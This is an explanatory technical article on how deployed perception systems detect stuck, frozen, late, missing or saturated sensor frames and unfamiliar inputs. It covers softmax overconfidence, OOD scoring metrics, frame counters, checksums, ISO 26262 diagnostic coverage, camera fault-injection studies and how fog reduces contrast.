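# Detecting faulty and unfamiliar sensor inputs in deployed perception systems

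## What makes a sensor frame fit for the model to process?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. In a car, it marks vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines in camera images; in a clinic, it may return a suspected diagnosis for a scan. Most perception systems now use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers fit these values to labelled examples, called the training data. The fitted network, or model, converts any array of pixel values into an answer, even if the image is all black or froze ten seconds ago.

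A frame is one reading from a sensor, such as one camera image or one sweep of a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. An input monitor is software that estimates whether each frame is fit for the model to process. A frame can be unfit for any model because the sensor failed, or unfit only for a particular model because its training data included nothing similar.

### One frame from lens to model

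Front cameras in cars commonly deliver 30 frames a second. Xiaomi's data-collection fleet records 11 synchronised camera streams at that rate, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of deliberately degraded driving video, also uses 30 frames a second. At this rate, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 0.9 metres between frames.

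*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security, describes how a camera turns light into an image. Light passes through the lens onto a grid of photosensitive elements. These measure brightness but not colour, so a mosaic of filters covers them. In the usual Bayer pattern, each block of four pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters. A readout circuit converts the measurements into numbers, often line by line, so the bottom of the image is captured slightly later than the top. The chip then corrects some faults itself, such as defective pixels. Many car sensors also merge several exposures, or several elements per pixel, to capture a dark tunnel and its bright exit in one image. Light beyond that range saturates the sensor, which then outputs its maximum value however bright the light is. The chip maker onsemi lists its AR0820 front-camera sensor at 8.3 megapixels,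 up to 40 frames a second and a dynamic range of about 140 decibels (roughly ten million to one), with built-in diagnostics.

A serial link carries the data to the image signal processor, which reconstructs full colour at every pixel, stores each value with fewer bits, adjusts colour and tone, and crops or shrinks the image to the size the model needs. These steps affect recognition as well as appearance. In *AdaptiveISP* (2024), colour correction, sharpening or blurring, and tone mapping (squeezing a wide brightness range into a narrower one) all made a clear difference to an object detector, while noise removal was not crucial. Later software also uses the processed image to set the sensor's exposure and gain, so a badly exposed frame can influence the next one.

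Only then does the model run, followed by some tidying of its output, such as the removal of duplicate boxes around the same car.

An input monitor can read raw values at the sensor, or it can read the same array as the model, after the image processor. Raw values reveal a dead pixel directly but give little indication of how the scene will look to the model. In the processed array, pixel correction and shrinking may already have hidden the fault. *DRIVE-C*, for instance, reduces its footage from 3840×2160 to 1280×720 pixels for release, a ninth of the original count, and one stuck pixel can easily vanish as a result. The fault may then be harmless too, at least until neighbouring pixels fail. In either position, the monitor can work alongside the model without altering it. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*,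 count this as a practical advantage, since developers need not retrain or recertify the model.

### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

Many models attach a probability to each answer, so a solution that needs fewer resources might be to reject the frames on which that probability is low.

Monitoring software usually has some fact to compare against. A perception system lacks one, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out: while the car is driving, no independent record shows whether there really was a pedestrian. The probability has to come from the model itself. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class it knows, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

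pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts raw scores of 8 for "car", 3 for "pedestrian" and 2 for "cyclist" into a probability of 0.99 for "car". It compares only the known classes and has no term for "none of these", so their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1, under a mild condition on the network. ReLU units, a common network component, pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once the factor is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region,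 where the gap between the top class's score and the rest grows in proportion to the factor. Softmax turns this widening gap into a probability approaching 1.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Their measurements are more relevant. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had an average top probability of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. Additional training on noise lowered the figure for noise to 0.10, the minimum possible with ten classes, and the figure for house numbers to 0.263. It did not lower the figure for CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs of other everyday objects that resemble the training images, which stayed at 0.764.

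Cheng and colleagues ran a similar demonstration with a network for handwritten digits. It labelled about 4,000 of 10,000 clothing pictures as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Dividing the raw scores by 3 before the softmax and rejecting everything with a top probability below 0.6 removed a large part of the clothing while preserving performance on digits. So confidence carries some information, but these networks and images are small, and a setting that separates digits from clothing may not separate clear roads from flooded ones. Schotschneider and colleagues still list confident errors on unfamiliar inputs as the main limit of monitors that rely on the output.

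Even perfectly calibrated confidence would not help detect some faults. If a camera keeps resending a sharp but outdated image of an empty road, a model is right to be highly confident that the image shows an empty road.

### Four reasons for unfitness

A sensor fault means that the hardware delivers a false or incomplete reading. The frozen camera is an example of a stuck-at fault, in which a pixel, a row or the whole frame stays the same even when the scene changes. Dropout is the loss of some or all of the data, such as a missing frame or missing lidar returns.

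With a spoiled view, the sensor works but something obstructs the light on its way in, for instance mud on the lens.

An unfamiliar condition changes how a scene looks but not what is in it. The standard example is a model trained on daytime images and used at night. This is called covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference between training and use in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|x), the probability that y is the correct label for input x, stays the same.

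An unfamiliar object is one of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a fox shown to a model that can only choose between "dog" and "cat". This is called semantic shift, and in this case P(y|x) itself changes. The fox may look a lot like a dog, which is part of the difficulty.

Frames like the training data are in-distribution, and frames unlike it are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Statistically, a sensor fault can also count as covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, includes blurred cameras, vibrating mounts and software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit among the causes of covariate shift. It is still useful to separate broken cameras, dirty lenses, night scenes and unfamiliar objects such as foxes, because they need different repairs: replacing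 the camera, wiping the lens, collecting night images or adding a class. Mud also destroys information that training cannot restore, whereas a night image may contain everything a better-trained model would need. Fog falls between the two, since it changes the look of nearby objects and erases distant ones.

### The design domain and the part the model has learned

Designers specify a system for certain conditions, such as types of road, hours of the day and amounts of rain. These make up its operational design domain, or ODD. A frame from inside the ODD can still be unfit for the model to process. The York review draws the ODD as a region within everything the system could meet, the model's coverage as a smaller region within the ODD, and, inside that coverage, pockets where the model still errs.

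Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A sign that appears in only a few training images may be inside the ODD but outside what the model has learned. A third sign might be well represented in the data, but the model never learned it with the training settings the developers chose, which gave the best overall score.

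An input monitor may catch the Chinese sign and the rare one, because both may differ measurably from the training images. It will miss the sign that the model failed to learn, because that frame resembles the training data and so gets a normal score, even though the model misreads the sign. Even the Chinese sign is hard to catch if it shares its shape and colours with a European one. The York paper calls this the feature gap, a large difference in meaning with little difference in appearance.

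Conversely, Hodge and colleagues stress that an OOD frame is not necessarily dangerous, since a system may cope well with something new. But the system's safety case, the documented argument that it is acceptably safe, no longer applies, because that argument assumes the ODD. Being out-of-distribution is therefore only a proxy for being unfit, though it is the proxy that most monitors measure.

### A score, a threshold and an action

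An input monitor computes an abnormality score for each frame and triggers an action if the score exceeds a threshold. The system may switch to other sensors, change to a slower and safer driving mode, or request that a person take over. In medicine, a doctor can check the scan.

Several checks help determine whether a frame is fit to process. A sensor-health flag marks a reading that is physically implausible or did not arrive properly. A density score measures how much probability density a model of the training data assigns to the frame. A reconstruction score measures how much the frame differs from a copy rebuilt by a network trained on normal frames. A coverage check tests whether the training data contained enough examples close to the frame. The last three rely on the idea of a training manifold, the thin region of input space near which the training data lie. Most possible arrays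 of pixel values look like television static, and street scenes occupy only a tiny part of the space.

Suppose a monitor has scored ten frames, six of them normal and four OOD:

| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | normal | normal | normal | normal | OOD | normal | OOD | normal | OOD | OOD |

No threshold completely separates the normal frames from the OOD frames. A threshold of 0.40 raises a false alarm on the normal frame at 0.60 and misses the OOD frame at 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 0.22 catches all four OOD frames but adds a second false alarm, at 0.30.

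AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Six normal and four OOD frames make 24 pairs. The OOD frame at 0.25 scores higher than four normal frames, the one at 0.50 higher than five, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 higher than all six. The OOD frame therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875.

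FPR95 is the share of OOD frames that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of normal frames. With only six normal frames, the monitor must accept all six, so the threshold must rise to 0.60. Two of the four OOD frames then pass, and FPR95 is 0.5. If the odd normal frame had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, FPR95 would have halved to 0.25, while AUROC would have risen only slightly, to 0.917. A few strange-looking normal frames can therefore give a monitor a high FPR95 even when its AUROC is respectable.

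Some papers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD frames and report the fraction of normal frames it rejects. In the table above, catching all four OOD frames means rejecting two of the six normal frames, which gives 0.33. The two versions are not comparable, and Hein and colleagues use the first. When they treated low confidence as a sign of abnormality, their CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 0.850 against images of house numbers, but its FPR95 was 0.783, so more than three quarters of those images passed as normal.

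Hodge and colleagues recommend that requirements state the rate of one error at a given rate of the other, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also warn against treating such rates as a measure of safety. At 30 frames a second, rejecting 5% of normal frames means three false alarms every two seconds, unless the system combines scores over time.

### Checks on the input and checks on the model

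A monitor can also check the model's internal activations or its outputs. Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes between input and answer, and the monitor compares them with values recorded during training. Output checks use the final probabilities or test whether successive answers agree. Input checks use the current frame, sometimes with earlier ones, and nothing from the model.

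Schotschneider and colleagues judge input checks effective against obvious anomalies but weaker on subtle ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitoring activations gives more insight into why a model errs but often takes a lot of computation. Outputs are simple to monitor but are subject to the overconfidence described above. An input check can finish before the model starts, and it needs no access to the network's internals, which a supplier may keep closed. Some input checks also remain valid when developers install a new network. A flag for a frozen camera still works, for example, whereas reference values for activations must be fitted again.

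## How are stuck, missing and saturated readings detected?

Sensor-health flags need no training data. They check each frame against known properties of a working sensor: each frame has a new number, frames arrive at a fixed rate, and the electronics always produce some noise. Each common fault violates at least one of these properties.

| Fault | Check that catches it | What can raise a false flag |
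|---|---|---|
| Stuck pixel or row | No change over time, or a large difference from neighbouring pixels | A black or saturated area |
| Frozen frame | Zero difference from the previous frame, or a repeated frame number | A still scene after denoising |
| Dropped frame | Gap in the frame numbers, or a watchdog timer | A sensor restart |
| Late frame | Age of the frame on arrival | Clocks that disagree |
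| Wrong timestamp | Comparison with the frame number and a second clock | A clock correction |
| Black frame | Mean brightness, read together with the exposure setting | A dark tunnel |
| Saturated region | Fraction of pixels at the maximum value | Low sun on a healthy sensor |
| Missing lidar returns | Count of returns per beam | Open sky, a wet road |

### Frame counters, watchdogs and timestamps

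The sensor numbers its frames. If nₜ is the number on the current frame and the counter has M possible values, the receiver computes

d = (nₜ − nₜ₋₁) mod M

A result of d = 1 is normal, d = 0 means that the same frame has arrived twice, and any larger d means that d − 1 frames are missing. An 8-bit counter starts again at 0 after 255, so a loss of exactly 256 frames, or about 8.5 seconds at 30 frames a second, would look normal. The sensor can also count the lines in each frame and the pixels in each line, which reveals missing rows and columns. In a 2018 paper on functional safety, onsemi points out that missing rows or columns make the frame unusable anyway.

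A counter does not help if the camera stops sending, because no new number arrives. A watchdog timer covers this case. The receiving software restarts it with every frame, and it raises a flag if it runs out. If a frame is due every 33 milliseconds, a limit of 50 milliseconds allows for small delays and flags a missing frame 17 milliseconds after it was due. For driver-monitoring cameras, Texas Instruments (2023) lists watchdogs against hangs during transmission, along with checks on the format of data packets.

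The cable between camera and computer can also fail. Texas Instruments' *Integrated Smart Sensor Health Monitoring for ADAS and Autonomous Driving* (2016) describes a chip at the camera end of the cable that checks the sensor's data using parity bits, each of which shows whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. An error detected there comes from the sensor, while one detected only at the computer end comes from the cable.

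A late frame may be perfectly sharp, so its age is the only clue:

age = time of use − time of capture

*CARE* (2026) uses camera images to decide where a lidar should measure next, and was tested on a vehicle with one camera. The newest camera frame was on average 0.11 to 0.14 seconds old when the software used it, and for one decision in twenty it was at least 0.42 seconds old. At 100 km/h, a car travels 3 to 4 metres in the average delay and almost 12 metres in 0.42 seconds. The software partly compensated by rotating the camera's evidence by the angle the vehicle had turned since the capture. In a separate garage session, the camera delivered no frames. The software fell back on its other information, but this did not replace the missing images, and newly visible objects received as few as 1 to 5 lidar measurement cells, compared with 117 to 123 in areas the lidar already covered.

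Correcting for age only works if the timestamp is right. A receiver can check that the timestamp advances by about 33 milliseconds for each step of the counter, and it can compare the timestamp with its own clock.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by Ingenuity's chief pilot Håvard Grip, describes a timestamp fault that the helicopter encountered on Mars on 22 May 2021. Ingenuity estimated its motion from an inertial measurement unit, which measures accelerations and rotation rates. Small errors in these measurements add up, so the helicopter also relied on a downward-looking camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the navigation software used the timestamp to predict where familiar surface features should appear, then corrected its estimates of position, velocity and tilt from the difference between the predicted and actual positions.

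About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost one picture and gave every later picture an inaccurate timestamp. The software compared each one with a prediction for the wrong moment and kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked. It still landed safely within about 5 metres of its target. The designers had given the control system a wide margin for errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the final descent, which stopped the oscillation.

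NASA does not describe how the timestamps went wrong, but such an error could persist if the software kept pictures and timestamps in separate queues and paired them in order. If one picture were lost and its timestamp remained, every later picture would receive the previous picture's timestamp. The timestamps would still advance by 33 milliseconds each, so a check on their spacing would not detect the error. If both the picture and the timestamp carried the frame number, the mismatch would show up on the next frame. At Ingenuity's speed of 4 metres a second, an error of one frame interval corresponds to 13 centimetres of ground.

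### Why a valid checksum does not prove a live image

A checksum is a short number computed from a longer block of data. Cameras commonly use a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, which treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. The sender transmits the remainder with the image, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A 32-bit CRC misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases.

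A matching checksum shows that the data arrived as sent. But if a camera's memory buffer keeps supplying the same image and the camera computes the checksum afterwards, every stale copy has a correct checksum.

A receiver can detect a frozen image by comparing each frame's checksum with the previous frame's. Noise changes at least some pixels in every live image, so two successive checksums should almost never match. If the checksum also covers the frame number, however, it changes with every frame even when the picture is frozen, so the comparison misses the fault. Texas Instruments describes the checksum comparison for screens that replace car mirrors, along with an alternative that compares frame numbers and timestamps across several frames.

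Conrad, Langner and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Functional Safety of Automotive Video Data Transmission and Processing Systems*, estimate that checksums can catch at least 99% of image corruptions. For frozen images they give no general figure, because the result depends on the video and on the regions the checksum covers. They also warn that compression or colour adjustment along the way can make checksums useless. A checksum does not distinguish the harmless changes these steps make to pixel values from damage.

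Frame numbers and timestamps have a similar weakness, as an attack in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) demonstrates. The attacker stops the camera and repeatedly sends one still image of a stop sign, increasing the frame number by one and the timestamp by 100 milliseconds, the camera's normal interval. A detector that checked the fixed fields of each message found nothing unusual. The frame-number detector missed the start of the attack because the attacker had continued from the last genuine number. It raised an alert only when the real camera restarted with a number that did not fit. The system also had three detectors that used the picture, based on the squared difference between frames, their brightness histograms, and the movement of recognisable points. A software fault that keeps wrapping an old picture in new messages would look the same as this attack,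 so a monitor needs at least one check on the pixel values.

### Test rows and test frames

Engineers can also place known values inside the sensor and check that they come out correctly. STMicroelectronics' patent *Image sensors for advanced driver assistance systems utilizing safety pixels* describes a sensor with two rows and two columns of test pixels around the picture. Each test pixel receives a known voltage from a chain of resistors instead of charge from a light-sensitive element. Test pixels and ordinary pixels share control lines, output lines and the converter that turns voltages into numbers, so a broken control line affects both the picture and a test pixel. One test row forms a ramp from dark to bright and the other forms two crossing ramps, so the position of a wrong value helps identify the failed line.

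Test rows contain no light-sensitive elements, so they cannot reveal a dead one in the middle of the picture. They also remain correct in a frozen frame, because the buffer repeats them with the rest of the image. To detect a freeze, the receiver still needs a value that changes between frames, such as the frame number.

Some sensors can instead send a complete test frame whose checksum the receiver knows. According to onsemi, such a frame often bypasses most of the analogue circuits, which take up more than half the circuit area in most modern sensors, so it mainly tests the transmission path. The sensor cannot take pictures while it sends the test frame. Onsemi makes sensors with built-in diagnostics and so has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the limited coverage follows from where the test frame enters the circuit.

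Gulati, Easwaran and colleagues (2015), in *Ensuring Imaging Subsystem Integrity in Camera Based Safety Systems*, a Texas Instruments patent application, describe software that tests the image processor while the car is driving. The software sends a stored frame through the processor and compares the checksum of the result with the expected one. The designers choose pixel values that use most entries of the processor's lookup tables and that would expose stuck data lines in its multiplications.

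The interval between tests depends on how long a fault may last before it becomes dangerous, which ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls the fault tolerant time interval. Gulati and colleagues put it at 70 to about 500 milliseconds for driver assistance. For an interval of t milliseconds and N frames a second, they insert a test frame after every

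i = t × N / 1000 − 1

camera frames. With t = 300 and N = 30, this gives 8. In that configuration the test detected more than 90% of faults in the image processor, and it needed about 13% more memory bandwidth and a clock rate 1.125 times as high.

### Checks on the pixel values

Let xₜ(i) be the value of pixel i in frame t, N the number of pixels, and x_max the highest value the sensor can report. Four simple measurements cover most of the remaining faults:

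- Mean absolute difference between successive frames: Dₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ |xₜ(i) − xₜ₋₁(i)|
- Fraction of saturated pixels: Sₜ = (number of pixels with xₜ(i) = x_max) / N
- Variance of one pixel over T frames: V(i) = (1/T) Σₜ (xₜ(i) − x̄(i))², where x̄(i) is the pixel's mean over those frames
- Lidar returns per beam: Rₜ(b) = number of pulses from beam b in sweep t that produced a return

A stuck pixel has a variance V(i) of 0, whereas a live pixel with random noise of 2 grey levels has a variance of about 4 even if nothing in the scene moves. The test is simple for one pixel, but an 8.3-megapixel camera at 30 frames a second delivers about 250 million values a second. onsemi warns that checking every pixel for several kinds of fault takes a significant share of a processor's time and memory.

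Comparing a pixel with its neighbours needs no history. Lefèvre, Debaud and colleagues (2021), in *A Fast and Low Cost Embedded Test Solution for CMOS Image Sensors*, calculate the average m of a few pixels in the same row, leaving out the pixel under test, and accept values between two limits:

lower limit = a_min × m + b_min

upper limit = a_max × m + b_max

A pixel fails if its value falls outside limits set around the average of its neighbours. In darkness, the limits are a fixed distance from that average. In bright light, they are a percentage of it, because the lens makes the centre of the image brighter than the edges. With limits of 80% and 120%, for example, a pixel whose neighbours average 100 passes if its value is between 80 and 120, so a hot pixel (one stuck at the maximum) would fail.

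In one factory test, each sensor is exposed only to uniform light or darkness. Lefèvre and colleagues ran this test in simulation on images from about 2,400 sensors and cut test time by about 30% without missing more defects. On the road, a distant tail light can differ from its surroundings just as a hot pixel does. But the tail light moves across the image as the car drives, while the hot pixel stays in the same place, so a monitor can require the difference to persist at the same pixel while the car is moving.

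According to onsemi, a receiver has almost no way to tell whether rows arrive in the right order. A repeated row is easier to find, because noise makes two rows from a live sensor differ even when they show a blank wall.

Low sun can cause false flags in the variance test because every pixel in a saturated region reads x_max, its noise disappears, and V(i) falls to zero. Ignoring all pixels at the maximum would avoid these false flags but would also hide hot pixels. The neighbour test helps because a hot pixel usually stands alone, whereas the sun saturates a whole patch. Shortening the exposure also distinguishes the two, since the bright patch shrinks and the hot pixel remains.

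The saturated fraction Sₜ measures how much of the view is lost to excess light. The sun's disc contributes little, because it is only about 17 pixels wide in a camera with 3840 pixels across a 120-degree view. If Sₜ reaches 5%, light has spread far beyond the disc, perhaps through scattering in the lens or reflection from a wet road (the next section covers how glare limits visibility). The sensor is healthy, so a "camera defective" flag would be false, but the affected part of the frame is still unfit for use. Engineers should compute Sₜ on raw values, because tone mapping may change x_max.

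The simplest check for black frames is whether the brightness histogram falls within an expected range. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) applied such a rule to a stereo camera for field robots. The rule caught a covered lens and prevented the software from analysing the images. The experimenters also kept a white square with a black cross permanently in view and checked that the software's 3D output placed it in the expected area, which tested the entire chain from the lens to the final calculation.

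A dark tunnel can also trigger a histogram rule, but the exposure setting helps distinguish it from a fault. If the image is black at the camera's longest exposure and highest gain, the surroundings may really be dark or something may be covering the lens. If it is black at a short exposure, 33 milliseconds after a bright frame, a fault is more likely. Images from the vehicle's other cameras can resolve many of the remaining cases. A learned score is a poor substitute for this check because some probability models give black frames normal scores.

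For a lidar, a failed laser emitter reduces Rₜ(b) to zero. The monitor has to compare each beam with its own recent counts and with the beams next to it. A single minimum for all beams would not work, because a beam aimed at the road may get a return from nearly every pulse, while a beam aimed above the horizon gets almost none on an open road. If a beam drops from 1,700 returns to none while both neighbours remain at 1,700, the emitter or its receiver has probably failed. A gradual fall across many beams suggests a cause outside the sensor. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list fog, rain and absorptive surfaces among the external causes of weak lidar signals, and loss of emitter power and wear in the scanning unit among the internal ones.

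### The frozen-frame test in numbers

Suppose a car is standing still and nothing in front of it moves. Each pixel has a fixed true value plus random noise with a standard deviation σ of 2 grey levels. Subtracting two frames cancels the true value and leaves the difference of two independent noise values, whose standard deviation is √2 × σ, or about 2.83. The mean absolute value of normally distributed noise is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. The expected result is therefore

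D = (2/√π) × σ ≈ 1.13 × 2 ≈ 2.3

The mean absolute pixel difference between consecutive frames, D, is 0 when the frame is frozen. In a 1280×720 image, D averages over 921,600 pixels, so for a live sensor it varies by only about 0.002 from one pair of frames to the next. A threshold of 1 grey level separates live frames from frozen ones almost perfectly.

Processing before the test can remove this gap:

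| Processing of the live, still scene | D, live | D, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 0 |
| Each output pixel is the average of 3×3 input pixels | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each output frame is one tenth new frame and nine tenths previous output | 0.16 | 0 |
| Video compression that copies unchanged blocks | 0 | 0 |

Averaging nine pixels divides the noise by 3, and so does shrinking an image to a ninth of its pixels if the software averages each block of nine. Denoising over time harms the test for frozen images more, because successive outputs share most of their content. Video compression stores only what has changed since the previous frame. If the noise in a block is small compared with the detail that the encoder preserves, the encoder copies the block unchanged, and a live camera's output becomes identical to a frozen camera's.

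With a threshold of 1, both forms of averaging would produce a false flag whenever the car waited in front of a still scene. A lower threshold could make the test work after averaging, but the right value would depend on the denoiser's settings, which often change with the light. No threshold works once compression has made the frames identical. Dark scenes have a related problem even without denoising. If the processor subtracts the sensor's base signal and sets negative results to zero, much of the image of a dark tunnel may be exactly zero, with no noise.

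The test is most reliable when run on raw data, before the denoiser. If only processed frames are available, the monitor can run the test only when the wheels are turning, since even a denoised image should change as the car moves. But then a camera that freezes at a pedestrian crossing goes unnoticed until the car sets off, when a current view of the crossing matters most. The monitor therefore has to rely on frame counters and timestamps while the car is stationary. Waiting for ten consecutive identical frames would reduce false flags, but it takes about a third of a second, which is longer than the 300-millisecond limit in the example by Gulati and colleagues.

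### Diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 measures the value of a check by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected or controlled failures / total failure rate

If a component has 100 failures in a billion hours and the checks catch 90 of them, coverage is 90%. The standard distinguishes low coverage (at least 60%), medium (at least 90%) and high (at least 99%). Raising coverage from 90% to 99% in this example cuts undetected failures from 10 to 1. Coverage is separate from the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which grades how demanding the safety requirements are, from A to D.

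A coverage figure applies to one check and one kind of failure, so a checksum with 99% coverage of corrupted data may still have poor coverage of frozen images. Conrad and colleagues therefore recommend a table with failures in the rows and checks in the columns. In their example, a check has medium coverage of one failure but only low coverage of another, so a design that needs medium coverage of both must add a second check. They collected more than 40 existing and proposed checks for video systems and found more than 30 ways a display alone can fail.

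Suppliers often take their coverage figures from a table in the standard that lists typical coverage for each kind of check. onsemi argues that this inflates the estimates, because the standard warns that coverage can vary with the implementation. The company recommends injecting faults and counting how many the checks detect. Testing every possible fault is impractical in a chip with more than 1.5 million logic gates, but a random sample is enough. By the usual formula for a proportion, about 385 random faults give a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is too wide to distinguish 90% coverage from 95%. Narrowing it to 1 point when coverage is near 90% takes about 3,500 faults.

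Even perfect diagnostic coverage would leave many frames unfit for use, because its calculation does not include conditions such as fog and low sun. Possenti and colleagues explain that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning equipment, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems that work as designed but still fall short, for instance in fog.

### Injecting camera faults into driving software

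Coverage measures how many faults the checks catch, while other experiments measure how much the faults affect perception. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) examined the parts of a camera and identified 26 failures. They simulated these with 130 configurations of altered images, from a single dead pixel to a completely black frame, and tested six object detectors on 480 or 500 street images per configuration. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of real cars a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

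The four detectors that used a single camera scored 86 to 89% on clean images. They tolerated 500 dead pixels well, falling at worst from 88% to 84%. Lens flare was much more harmful, reducing one detector from 87% to 60% and another from 89% to 57%. A simulated colour filter failure reduced most detectors to below 10%. Two further detectors used a pair of cameras, and strong changes in brightness severely impaired them even though only one camera was faulty.

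Ceccarelli and Secci then connected a self-driving program to CARLA, a driving simulator. They did 150 runs with clean images and 150 with each of 17 camera failures, which they simulated by altering every image before the program received it. This came to 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. The program's only inputs were one 384×160-pixel camera image and the car's speed. A run ended when the car reached its destination, collided or ran out of time.

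The car had 4 collisions in 150 runs with clean images, 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with banding (parallel stripes across the image), differences too small to mean much. Black frames, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were the worst faults. The car still completed some straight routes with a black image because it drove forward blindly and met no obstacle, so a monitor cannot rely on the absence of a crash to confirm that the camera works.

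The results for 200 dead pixels, about 0.3% of the image, are harder to interpret. The paper describes the driving program as robust against them but later cites the collisions in the same condition as evidence that small visual defects affect driving. The study also omitted failures in which the camera delivers no image, and its 17 driving conditions included neither frozen nor late frames, so it does not measure the harm caused by the faults that checksums and counters target.

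Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that a car with an injected fault might have crashed anyway, and that single-camera studies ignore the help of other sensors. Ceccarelli and Secci's fault-free runs partly answer the first objection by showing how often the program collides without a fault, but they don't show which individual crashes a fault caused. Tian and colleagues run each scenario with and without the fault to find the safety violations it caused. Their method, FADE, covers lidar faults and 16 types of camera fault, 7 caused by damage to the camera and 9 by its surroundings. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising test cases, searches for the settings that cause violations.

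FADE found violations in simulation when applied to Baidu Apollo, a driving system that combines cameras and lidar. More than 60% of these also occurred in repeat tests on a real vehicle, so a second type of sensor does not make camera faults harmless. The figure does not measure how often faults cause accidents on the road, because the search deliberately selects bad cases.

*Lagrange* (2026), a driving model tested on recorded city drives, gives a more favourable result. Its developers randomly removed one camera's images and still measured a collision rate below 1%, which they attribute to overlapping camera views and information about the car's own motion. They evaluated the model themselves, and other road users in a recording cannot react to what it does. A missing camera is also a relatively easy fault to handle because its absence is obvious, whereas a frozen camera keeps supplying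 plausible images that contradict the other cameras.

Possenti and colleagues note that systems combining several sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. They released a toolkit with 94 routines that imitate faults (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity. It inserts faults in bursts and labels every frame with its fault type and severity, so developers can count how many faulty frames a monitor catches and how many good ones it rejects. The paper's examples show the altered data but give no detection rates. Public driving datasets are a poor substitute because they focus on bad weather and contain few hardware faults.

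## How does a system notice that fog, dirt or glare has spoiled its view?

A camera with mud on its lens can pass every check in the previous section, because the sensor itself still works. Front cameras usually sit behind the windscreen, where the wipers keep the glass fairly clean. Side and rear cameras are mostly exposed to the weather, according to *WoodScape* (2019), a dataset of fisheye driving images.

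### How fog removes contrast

Fog droplets scatter some of the light from a car ahead out of its path, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera. The standard optical model, known as Koschmieder's law, combines both effects:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is the brightness the camera records, A is the brightness of the fog itself, t is the share of the light that gets through, d is the distance in metres, and β measures the fog's density.

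Two points on the back of the same car are at the same distance, so the fog adds the same amount of light to both. Subtracting one from the other removes that amount:

I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂) × exp(−βd)

The difference between the two points, and so the contrast, falls exponentially with distance at a rate β. Visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, so exp(−βV) = 0.05, which gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. Fog is officially defined as visibility below 1 km, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses this to derive a minimum β of 0.003 per metre.

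At 100 m visibility, β is 0.03, and a car 50 m ahead keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast. If its rear window and bodywork differ by 60 grey levels in clear air, they differ by 13 in this fog. If the car is 100 m away, they differ by 3, barely more than the sensor noise of 2 grey levels assumed in the frozen-frame example.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fraction of its signal that gets through is exp(−2βd), or 5% at 50 m in the same fog.

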